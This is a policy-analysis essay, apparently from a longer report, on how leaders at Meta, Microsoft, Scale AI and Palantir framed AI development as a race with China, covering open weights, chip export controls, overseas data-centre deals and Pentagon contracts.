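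The first reply supports the critics' point, because a ban that nobody can enforce does not keep a model from an army. The second is more persuasive about ChatBIT, but it applies only to old models, and Chinese researchers could already download Llama 3.1. The second reply also weakens Zuckerberg's case, because if Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies, openness was no longer a particularly American strength.

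Meyer doubted that Meta had rushed out Clegg's announcement in response to Reuters, because arranging so many partnerships would have taken more than a few days. But the Reuters report made the announcement more useful to Meta. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT as a reason to pass the ENFORCE Act, and Meta could now say that restricting Llama would also hurt the Pentagon's suppliers.

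### The same aim, the opposite policy

Amodei and Meta disagreed about what it means to lead in AI. In Amodei's strategy, a coalition leads by having the most capable models and the chips to run them, so it should withhold both from its rivals. Clegg thought a country leads when the rest of the world builds on its technology, which can't become a standard if the country withholds it. His view is a version of the diffusion argument.

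Zuckerberg and Amodei also disagreed about what governments can control. Amodei relied on restricting chips, which are much harder to copy than files, and never claimed that secrets would stay safe forever. Zuckerberg's argument that a thief could carry a model out on a thumb drive doesn't apply to chips. In principle a government could restrict chips and leave weights open, and Amodei said in 2026 that he didn't want to ban open weights.

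In practice the two policies still conflict, because publishing a model shares the results of the computing used to train it. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough chips to train a 405-billion-parameter model can download one and adapt it with far less computing power. Cheung describes Chinese researchers doing this with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. If one layer of a model is a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, or 25 million, the addition might be two strips of 5,000 by 8, or 80,000 numbers in total, about 0.3% of the original.

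Clegg's comparison with Android is only partly convincing. Sexton credits Android's openness with winning it 3.9 billion users and putting an American operating system on almost every smartphone. But he also notes that the Chinese company Huawei built its own closed system, HarmonyOS, on Android. And Android has an app store, which makes it hard for phone makers and their customers to leave. A developer who has built on Llama can switch to a Chinese model much more easily.

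### Who leads in open models now

Many developers did switch. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the best closed ones. By January 2025, DeepSeek had published models that Sexton considered competitive with OpenAI's. In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* said that China dominates open-weight models.

Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones depend on the test:

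- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of AI capability.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.
- Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, judged that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5.

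In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap between open-weight and closed models from scores published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

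This record counts against the first step of Zuckerberg's argument, though not decisively. If spies were regularly supplying Chinese laboratories with the best closed models, those laboratories should not be months behind, so closing a model seems to deny them something. But a few months is a small gain compared with what startups and universities lose. Part of China's progress may also come from distillation. That would support a weaker form of Zuckerberg's premise, that a company cannot sell access to a model and keep all its abilities to itself.

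The third step has held up worst, because Chinese companies now practise openness more successfully than American ones. Clegg was right to warn that China would compete to supply the world's open models, but his remedy has held up less well. Llama was free to download and still lost its place, because developers wanted open models that were also good.

### Second thoughts

Meta became more cautious about openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short essay on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves each person's own goals. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reports that he cited the risks of such AI as the reason to be careful about what Meta released openly. By then Meta had hired Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and was building a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to an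 article in Jewish World Review, the group prioritized closed models that Meta could charge for, and Llama seemed likely to be retired.

In 2024 Zuckerberg said that closing American models would put the United States at a disadvantage. Safety is still a respectable reason to hold a model back. He also said that publishing Meta's models did the company little financial harm because it didn't sell access to them, but that stopped being true once Meta started to charge.

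Clegg, who left Meta after the 2024 election, now doubts that America can win. In *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg* (Albergotti, 2025), he compares today's American confidence with that of British industrialists in the age of steam, who may have thought the world would revolve around them forever. In his book *How to Save the Internet* (2025), he criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can beat China and keep dominating technology. He wants the United States to share data and infrastructure with its allies instead, and warns that protectionism will drive many countries to China for help.

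This partly matches his 2024 post, in which he also feared that other countries would build on Chinese technology if America withheld its own. But in 2024 he presented American leadership as the way to secure a good standard, and by 2025 he thought American dominance was ending. He was also free to say so because he no longer spoke for the company.

### The industry letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived the argument for openness. Fortune (2026) describes a possible American ban on Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed such a ban in his first post on X. On 24 July he shared an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, while the programmer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with organising it.

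Meta was one of the 25 original signatories, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, SpaceX and Scale AI. Anthropic did not sign. Some signatories were not American, including the French AI company Mistral and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

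The signatories argued that open models let organisations control their own data, avoid dependence on one supplier and use a cheaper model when they don't need the best. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared training data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers would find faults a single company would miss.

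The letter never mentions China, so despite its title it isn't race rhetoric. The signatories wrote that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals and farms, without saying who would lose. They had a practical reason to leave China out, since many of the best open models were Chinese and a warning about China would have strengthened the case for the ban they were trying to prevent.

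They also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found only this part of the letter surprising. OpenAI and Google both signed, even though they sell access to closed models and so had a reason to object.

Amodei's reply of 27 July, posted on Anthropic's website, included an objection that has little to do with China. He doubted that defenders always benefit as much as attackers do. He worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The signatories' best example, cybersecurity, has little relevance to biology because a company can sometimes repair a fault in hours.

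Zuckerberg made his own case in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed four days after the industry letter. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him as writing that the question was "who will have access" to superintelligence. On 10 August he published a 6,500-word essay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he worried more about the concentration of power than about any other AI risk, and that he wanted the United States and other democracies to lead. Meta would publish the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and later those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

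As in 2018, China was used as an argument for light regulation. Zuckerberg wrote that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. Hassabis had just proposed that developers submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release.

That warning is hard to reconcile with open weights. If a month matters so much, publishing a leading American model would be a serious mistake, because Chinese laboratories that were three months behind could catch up by downloading it. Zuckerberg could answer that China gains little because the models Meta publishes are weaker than the best closed ones, but weaker models are also less likely to become the standard on which the rest of the world builds.

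## Microsoft: Brad Smith on American exports and Mustafa Suleyman on China

Microsoft rents out computing power and software from data centres in about 40 countries. Its president, Brad Smith, described getting the rest of the world to use them as the most important part of a race with China, but he began to do so only in January 2025, two months after the US presidential election. In 2024 the most direct comment on such a race from a Microsoft leader came from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, who warned that talk of a new Cold War could bring one about.

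### Containing AI, not China

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. He left Google in 2022 and started another AI company, Inflection, and Microsoft hired him from there in March 2024. His main theme is the containment of AI. The word "containment" comes from the early Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan wanted to keep the Soviet Union behind its borders. Two months before joining Microsoft, Suleyman argued in *Containment for AI* (2024) that every basic technology spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. He expected AI to spread the same way, and wanted licences, audits, better technical safety and international treaties to keep people in control of it.

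He wrote that this was "not containment in the geopolitical sense". He wanted a balance of power "not between competing actors but between humans and their tools". He didn't name China, and he mentioned hostile governments only once, listing them with fringe parties and lone individuals as possible makers of fake images.

Someone who holds this view can still support restrictions on chips. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman suggested using choke points in the hardware supply to buy time. But restrictions meant to give everyone time to make AI safe have to slow American companies too, whereas Amodei wanted export controls because they slow America's rivals.

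Suleyman spoke about China in June 2024, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at the Aspen Ideas Festival. Kowatek's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says he loves Sam Altman*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, quotes him at length. When he said "We have to stop framing everything as a ferocious race", he was answering a question about Microsoft's rivalry with OpenAI, not about China. On China, he addressed "my good friends in DC and the military industrial complex". If they assumed "that it can only be a new Cold War", he said, they would get one, "because it will become a self-fulfilling prophecy". The Chinese "will fear that we fear that we're going to be adversarial", he said, and so would become adversarial too. He wanted Americans to "find ways to cooperate, be respectful of them", while acknowledging that China had "a different set of values".

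This framing is internationalist, and Suleyman came closer than Hassabis did that year to attacking race rhetoric itself. His reasoning is plausible, since each government has to guess what the other intends and may treat hostile language as evidence. But by June 2024 China also had twenty months of American restrictions on its supply of advanced chips to react to. Kinder words from Washington would not have removed those restrictions, and Suleyman didn't say whether he would relax them or what the two countries should do together.

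Suleyman also said in the interview that China was "building their own technology ecosystem, and they're spreading that around the world", and he thought Americans should pay close attention. Smith soon made this worry the centre of his case for a race, but Suleyman did not argue for one. He said that if public debate slowed AI development by six to eighteen months or longer, it would be "time well spent", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that America had to beat China.

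### The G42 deal

Smith's most important dealings with the subject in 2024 were commercial. In April Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which had worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Microsoft received a minority stake and Smith joined G42's board. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei's hardware from its AI infrastructure. Fast Company Middle East cites a *New York Times* report that the agreement covered Chinese equipment in general and put protections on the AI products Microsoft shared.

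DIGITIMES reports that American and Emirati officials took part in the year-long negotiations. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which Microsoft (2024) said they had developed "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft would use G42's data centres to reach customers in Africa and Central Asia.

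Microsoft's deal with G42 was a victory over a Chinese competitor, but Smith didn't describe it as one. EnterpriseAM quotes him as saying it could "bring the cloud and AI to the global south probably a decade faster". Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, did talk about the rivalry. In June he said the government wanted to change the situation in places like the UAE, where G42 had been working with Huawei. Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei* quotes him as welcoming "the effort to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei".

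Smith was therefore already carrying out the policy he would recommend in 2025, in which an American company enters a third country, Chinese equipment is removed, and security conditions reassure Washington. He later changed mainly how he explained the policy.

### Microsoft's own business in China

On 13 June 2024 Smith had to defend Microsoft before the House Committee on Homeland Security. The previous summer, hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior State Department officials. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024) reports that the victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) addressed a federal review board's report on the intrusion and accepted the company's responsibility.

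Committee members then asked why Microsoft still did business in China, where a 2017 law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. According to CyberScoop, Smith replied that Microsoft's cloud business there let American companies keep their trade secrets in an American data centre, to which the Chinese government had no access. Whenever anything like a request came, he said, "I always ensure we say 'no'". Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida criticised the answer. It offered little assurance, because a company that refuses an order under Chinese law may have to comply or leave, and Smith did not say which Microsoft would do.

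Feng reports in *Microsoft has limited exposure to China, but US lawmakers still raise questions* that China provided only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue and that the company was reducing its engineering team there. On sales of more than $200 billion a year, that share is still over $3 billion, but Microsoft could withstand losing it if it offended Beijing. In June 2024, though, it was poorly placed to lecture anyone about China, because its own failures had let Chinese hackers into US government email.

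### The golden opportunity

Smith took up race rhetoric on 3 January 2025. GeekWire notes that this was the first day of the new Congress and about two weeks before Trump's second term. In Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), Smith called AI "the electricity of our age" and set out three things that America needed:

- **Technology and infrastructure:** The government should spend more on basic research. Microsoft was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States.
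- **Skills:** The country should adopt a national strategy to teach people to use AI. Microsoft planned to train 2.5 million Americans that year.
- **Exports:** America should promote its AI to "allies and friends", because China was trying to do the same with its own.

The $80 billion was less of a response to the new president than it may have seemed, because Microsoft's fiscal year had begun in July 2024. The company also had money at stake in export policy. If more than half of the $80 billion stayed in the United States, up to $40 billion could go abroad in a single year, and Microsoft needed permission to send American chips to many of the countries where it might be spent.

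The post is clearly race rhetoric by the five markers. Smith named China, wanted America to "win the essential race", made requests and left no room for cooperation with Beijing. But he did not frame the race as democracies against autocracies, an omission that suited Microsoft because its best-known foreign partner came from an absolute monarchy. He mentioned democracies only once, as partners in regulation, and praised American ties with the Middle East.

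*Microsoft promotes American first AI*, a news report from the time, called the post "much more nationalistic" and connected the change of tone with Trump's return. Smith also credited Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, and he praised it again in Davos later that month. GZERO Media's *Trump's early action on AI* describes the order's main aims as research, skills and foreign markets. These match the three parts of Smith's post, which he evidently arranged with Trump in mind.

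### The lesson of telecoms

China appears mainly in the part of the post about exports. Smith supported controls that keep sensitive AI components in secure data centres, but thought "an even more important element" of the competition was the race to spread each country's technology abroad. He based this on the history of telephone equipment:

1. American and European companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia made the early products and set the international standards.
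2. Huawei improved its products, the Chinese government subsidised their sale, and they became the backbone of many countries' networks, especially in the developing world.
3. By 2020 the first Trump administration was treating Huawei's 5G equipment as a security problem, when much of it was already in place.
4. China now seems to be repeating the strategy with AI. It has begun to offer developing countries subsidised chips and promises to build data centres for them.
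5. A country that standardises on one AI platform will probably keep using it, so the "fastest first mover" is likely to win.

Smith concluded that the American government should help its companies expand quickly. He didn't think it had to match Chinese subsidies, because private investors could spend more. Microsoft alone had announced over $35 billion of investment in 14 countries. He warned against "heavy-handed regulations" and asked for a "pragmatic export control policy" that gave friendly countries a reliable supply.

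Smith's own account of the history does not fit well with the conclusion that the first company into a market keeps it. The Western companies moved first but lost to Huawei, which came later with improved products and cheap, state-supported sales. That is a reason to worry about prices and financing, and perhaps to subsidise American exports after all.

The comparison is more convincing about the cost of switching, but only for part of the AI business. Like a phone network, a data centre full of chips is expensive to replace. Switching AI models can be fairly easy, though, and a data centre with American chips can run Chinese models. Describing the AI industry to the Senate that May, Smith listed DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models belong to what he called the platform layer. A cloud company can earn money whichever model its customers choose. America could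 therefore win the infrastructure race Smith described even if China won the race for models that Clegg described.

### The dispute over country limits

Ten days after Smith's post, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of American chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* Close allies such as Britain and Canada faced few limits. Many other partners could import a limited number of advanced chips, and rivals such as China and Russia could import none.

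In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (27 February 2025), Smith attacked the limits on middle-tier countries. He listed nine countries in that tier as American friends, including Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. He wrote that customers there had to know they could buy more computing power in future. If they doubted it, they would look elsewhere, and the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

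Smith again chose arguments the new administration would like. He praised Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, mentioned the trade deficit, and pointed out that Microsoft's data centres in Poland would use backup generators made in Indiana.

Smith objected to the rule's limits on quantity but did not want to abolish the rule. He asked the government to keep the requirements that chips go only to certified, secure data centres and that operators prevent adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to enforce them.

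Amodei and Pottinger had also asked for security standards that January, but they wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest partners. Whether that restriction is needed depends on the danger one fears. Good inspections may be enough to stop chips or services from leaking to China, and for that purpose a large data centre is no worse than several small ones. But only a limit on quantity will prevent a government outside the inner circle of allies from acquiring enormous computing power of its own. Smith wrote about leaks to China and ignored this other danger, although two of the nine friends on his list were Gulf monarchies.

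Smith also exaggerated how easily customers could turn to China. In January he had written that American companies had better technology "from chips to AI models to software applications", and that Chinese chips were scarce. A country that reached its limit in 2025 would have found it hard to buy the same computing power from Huawei. But governments and companies plan data centres years ahead, so an American limit could still give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Nvidia uses a similar argument to defend selling chips to China itself, but Smith didn't ask for permission to do that.

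### The Senate hearing and the case for diffusion

On 8 May 2025 Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee beside Altman and executives of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, he said the committee's notice "aptly" called AI a race. He divided the race into innovation, diffusion at home and exports, and wanted America to win all three. Five days later the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule.

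The testimony contains Smith's fullest argument for diffusion. He began with what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that changes nearly every part of an economy, as electricity did and a single-use tool like the lawn mower did not. The benefit of such a technology depends on how many people use it and how well, so the country that invents it may gain less than the one that adopts it fastest. Smith gave the example of the United States, which overtook Britain in the nineteenth century by using electricity and machine tools more widely than anyone else. On this view, a ranking of the best AI models is a poor guide to which country is ahead.

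He therefore asked for faster federal permits for power lines and data centres, and half a million new electricians over ten years. He also wanted AI lessons in schools and colleges, more government use of AI, and public data for training models. These are sensible ways to spread a technology, and several would help Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, businesses and government agencies.

Most of them have little to do with beating China, however. An American hospital that uses AI well does not leave a Chinese one worse off. Only exports involve direct competition, because a country that buys one side's data centres may not need the other's. By calling domestic adoption a race as well, Smith made an ordinary programme of training and construction sound as urgent as security policy.

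Smith partly agreed with Jeffrey Ding, the critic of Anthropic's 2026 paper, that technologies like AI spread slowly. In July 2025 he told CSIS, a think tank on whose board he sits, that no technology had come into everyday use by 80 per cent of Americans in under ten years (*The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*). He expected AI to take twenty years or less. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in January that much of the contest would probably play out within four years, unless countries choose their suppliers long before most people use AI.

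In the same interview Smith said that companies and development banks should work together "so that American AI reaches Africa before Chinese AI rules the continent". This was his plainest race rhetoric. As a model for safe exports, he offered the agreements under which the United States has supplied nuclear power technology to more than 50 countries since the 1950s. Each buyer promises not to build bombs with it or pass the material on. Amodei had used the same period in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a model for sharing benefits to win allies for a coalition. Smith used it to argue that a seller can control a dangerous product after it leaves the country.

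Smith said that this system had worked well for seven decades, and mentioned in the same answer that American forces had just acted against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran is an awkward example because the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with it in 1957, when the Shah was an American ally, and later supplied its first research reactor. An agreement can bind a friendly government, but a data centre may still be running after that government turns hostile.

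### From winning the race to fearing it

In 2026 Smith turned from speeding up AI to making it safe. In July, after the government suddenly used export controls against Anthropic and OpenAI, he complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026). This was consistent with his wish the year before for predictable export rules. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still talking about who would win. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 unsettled American technology shares, he told CNN that trust would matter more than price, according to The News International's *Trust, not price, will decide US-China AI race* (2026).

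By October Smith was asking for much more. He told the BBC, "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). He wanted global rules, including an emergency brake for developers and incident reports (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*).

On 8 December he published an essay warning that AI was "slipping beyond our control". He complained that the companies were racing "without rules" and towards no clear finish line, and that they and their governments had given in to a dangerous fatalism. Suleyman had rejected the idea of a finish line at Aspen two and a half years earlier, and he now joined Smith in asking the government to define a "safe frontier" for AI development. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police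 themselves*, lists Microsoft's five requests:

- legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities;
- safety regulation of the most advanced models, including government tests;
- a duty on cloud companies to know which customers are using AI models;
- better preparation for AI incidents;
- stronger international collaboration.

ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) reports that Smith also wanted the government to have the power to "halt and delay the release of a model", and that he suggested moving some of the riskiest research into government laboratories. In January 2025 he had written that the United States could not risk slowing its own companies.

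Smith had reasons to change his mind. AI models had become much more capable, and he pointed to a "dramatic surge in cyberattacks". The new rules would burden Microsoft, which builds its own models and would have to check its cloud customers. But they would also suit the way it sells AI abroad. Smith had told CSIS that trust was America's most important advantage over China, and a serious accident with an American model could destroy that trust.

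Smith has yet to reconcile the new requests with his earlier argument about speed. If Washington can halt a release, it can delay every developer that sells in the United States, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from building data centres in Africa in the meantime. In 2025, Smith wanted to prevent this by getting there first.

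## Scale AI and Palantir: companies that sell AI for defence

Scale AI and Palantir both work for the American military. Their leaders presented AI as a contest with hostile states before Altman and Amodei did so in their essays, and they held to that view in 2024. Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale AI, wrote about an "AI war" with China in 2022 and was still using the phrase in January 2025. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued in 2023 that America should build AI weapons and that its engineers had a duty to help the state.

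### What the two companies sell

AI models learn from examples, and for many tasks people have to write or label the examples first. Wang co-founded Scale in 2016, at 19, to organise this work, and the company pays hundreds of thousands of contractors to do it. Its first customers were makers of self-driving cars. In his testimony to a House committee, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) listed Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among Scale's customers. For the Pentagon, Scale labels satellite images, tests AI systems and is building Thunderforge, which uses AI agents to speed up military planning.

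Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that its staff can search and act on it. Its customers include police forces, hospitals and airlines, but it is best known for military work. Its Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir stepped in.

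Pentagon contracts often have a ceiling, the most the government may spend through them, and headlines tend to report the ceiling. These are the main ones:

- **Scale, January 2022:** an agreement to test AI systems, with a ceiling of $249 million. Scale AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen it as a "government-wide AI partner". But JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, made such agreements with 79 vendors, and HigherGov's *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, a procurement record last updated in April 2025, shows no money committed through Scale's.
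- **Palantir, May 2024:** $480 million for the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir was the only bidder. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, "in anticipation of future demand", as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. HigherGov lists about $329 million as committed so far.
- **Palantir, December 2024:** $400.7 million over up to four years for Vantage, the Army's data analysis system, with a ceiling of $618.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024).
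- **Palantir, July 2025:** an Army agreement that merged 75 contracts into one and allows up to $10 billion of purchases over ten years. The U.S. Army (2025) stressed that this was a maximum and not a commitment.
- **Scale, September 2025:** an agreement worth up to $100 million, which the Pentagon raised to $500 million in May 2026.

Transformer cites the $249 million and the $10 billion as evidence that the two companies won lucrative contracts while warning about China. Palantir certainly did, but Scale's 2022 agreement may have earned it nothing.

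### Wang's "AI war", 2022 to 2024

In *The AI War and How to Win It*, Wang asked, "Will authoritarianism prevail over democracy?" He predicted that whoever won in AI this decade would dominate the world economically and militarily for the next fifty years. He expected drone swarms and AI commanders to outfight human forces within ten years, and believed China was preparing for this while the Pentagon was still paying for aircraft carriers.

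Wang wanted the Pentagon to collect and prepare the data from its own sensors, much of which it threw away. He also wanted it to start several large AI programmes, train its commanders to use the technology, and move a quarter of its budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. On the 2020 budget he cited, that would be about $173 billion a year, though it could include ordinary weapons with AI added. The essay meets all five markers of race rhetoric and leaves no room for cooperation. Wang also told readers that Scale was developing products for the Pentagon.

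The fifty-year prediction is the weakest part of Wang's argument. He supported it with the example of the atomic bomb, which he credited with decades of American-led peace. But America's monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, so most of that peace came after the monopoly ended.

Wang repeated the argument to a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023. According to Transformer, he testified that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brings new technology into its armed forces fastest "wins". The committee's record of the hearing, *Man and Machine*, includes the full text of his essay.

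In mid-2024 Wang was just as worried about China but more measured about AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, he said that AI was "almost certainly" a military technology and that advanced systems might neutralise an enemy's nuclear arsenal. He thought AGI by 2027 was possible, but less likely than his friend Leopold Aschenbrenner believed. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just published a widely read essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before China.

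Wang also considered American leadership "the default path", because the best Chinese models were nearly copies of American ones. He was more worried about theft. He said there was "no way that the United States will win" with security as weak as it was at the private laboratories. If AGI were close, he would lock the laboratories down, perhaps under a government agency, and accept slower commercial use. This would have burdened Scale's best customers. His proposal for a national repository of AI training data, to which American scientists would contribute their expertise, would have suited Scale better.

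### The letter to Trump

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." It directed readers to a letter, which Scale AI published on its website, with five requests:

1. **Spending:** The government should spend more than China on putting AI to use, and shift money from algorithms to computing power and data. This would bring Scale business directly, since it sells data.
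2. **Workforce:** A task force should review regulations so that the "AI workforce of the future" can flourish. Scale depends on a huge number of contractors, so looser rules for such work could lower its costs.
3. **Government data:** All federal agencies should become "AI-ready" by 2027. This is the closest match to Scale's business. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, uses the same term for what the company sells to the Pentagon.
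4. **Energy:** The government should aim for the cheapest electricity in the world. Scale would gain only indirectly, if its customers built more data centres and needed more data.
5. **Safety:** Regulators should write rules for particular uses of AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology should develop tests for advanced models. Scale sells testing, so it could gain here too.

Wang justified the first request by comparing the government's AI spending with that of the leading technology companies. The companies spent about 60% on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, he wrote, while the government spent roughly 90% on algorithms. But much of what he counted as algorithms was academic research. Companies can spend little on such research partly because universities do it with public money, so a government that copied the companies' proportions might underfund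 research they rely on.

The letter uses the language of a race, but doesn't frame it as democracy against autocracy, as the 2022 essay did. Wang wrote of "victory" over adversaries and never mentioned democracy. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports an interview in which he said that AI needed the right safety standards, but added: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

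### Does China spend ten times as much?

Wang wrote in the letter that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption", but gave no source. He had used a tenfold figure in 2022 for something else.

In the 2022 essay, Wang put military spending on AI in 2020 at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion in China and $800 million to $1.3 billion in the United States. By those figures, China spent about twice as much. He reached his figure of ten times by comparing AI's share of the two military budgets, budgets he put at $178 billion for China and $693 billion for the United States. But AI's share was 0.9% to 1.5% in China and 0.12% to 0.19% in the United States, a ratio of only about eight.

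The same estimates appear in *Harnessed Lightning*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but its conclusion is very different. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 AI contracts of the Chinese armed forces and state arms makers, and judged that China's military spending on AI was "likely on par with" America's. They noted that the Pentagon had spent a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang left this out, although 35% of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Including this spending brings the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, more than China's. The Chinese figures are rough, however, because the most expensive projects are probably secret.

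This doesn't disprove the claim in the letter, which includes civilian spending and covers a later period. Scale may have made its own estimate. Wang told the House committee in April 2025 that the company's analysis of public materials showed China spending billions a year on AI-ready data alone. But nobody outside Scale could check the number he gave the president, and his earlier tenfold figure had not held up.

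### A show of hands in Doha

A month after the advertisement, Wang spoke on the opening night of Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. Axios asked the audience whether they agreed that America must win the AI war. According to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025), fewer than half a dozen people raised their hands to agree, and almost everyone else who voted disagreed. These were the kind of people an American company hopes to sell to abroad, though a show of hands is a poor measure of world opinion and people in Doha had little reason to want an American victory.

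Scale announced a deal with Qatar's government the same day. Like Microsoft in the Emirates, it therefore had a reason not to dwell on democracy, and Wang adjusted his language. He still said that nearly every country would end up building on either American or Chinese technology, and that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into" it. But he added that AI should reflect the cultural differences between countries, and that Scale was working on this.

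In March 2025 Wang co-wrote a paper that took a more cautious view of the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers. They argued that if one country tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would probably sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. By this reasoning, America can't safely win the most important part of the "AI war". Wang could reply that it should still lead in drones, chips and military software, which the three also wanted, but the advertisement didn't limit the "AI war" to those areas.

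### Wang's own reasons, and his move to Meta

Wang traces his views to his childhood in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American scientists built the first atomic bombs and his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory. His parents had emigrated from China and, he told ChinaTalk, "hate the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He also said that, because of how he looks, he had to begin meetings with officials by explaining where he grew up and that he wanted America to win.

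A visit to China in 2018 reinforced this. In CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang recalled that every AI company he saw there was working on facial recognition and surveillance, and was good at it. He decided that Scale had a "moral imperative" to help the American military. Some investors and employees objected, and several employees left.

He told ChinaTalk that Scale could have grown more easily without military customers. The evidence mostly supports him. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, reported that selling data to AI companies was still Scale's biggest source of revenue. But a company can also take on a difficult customer early because it expects to sell that customer much more later.

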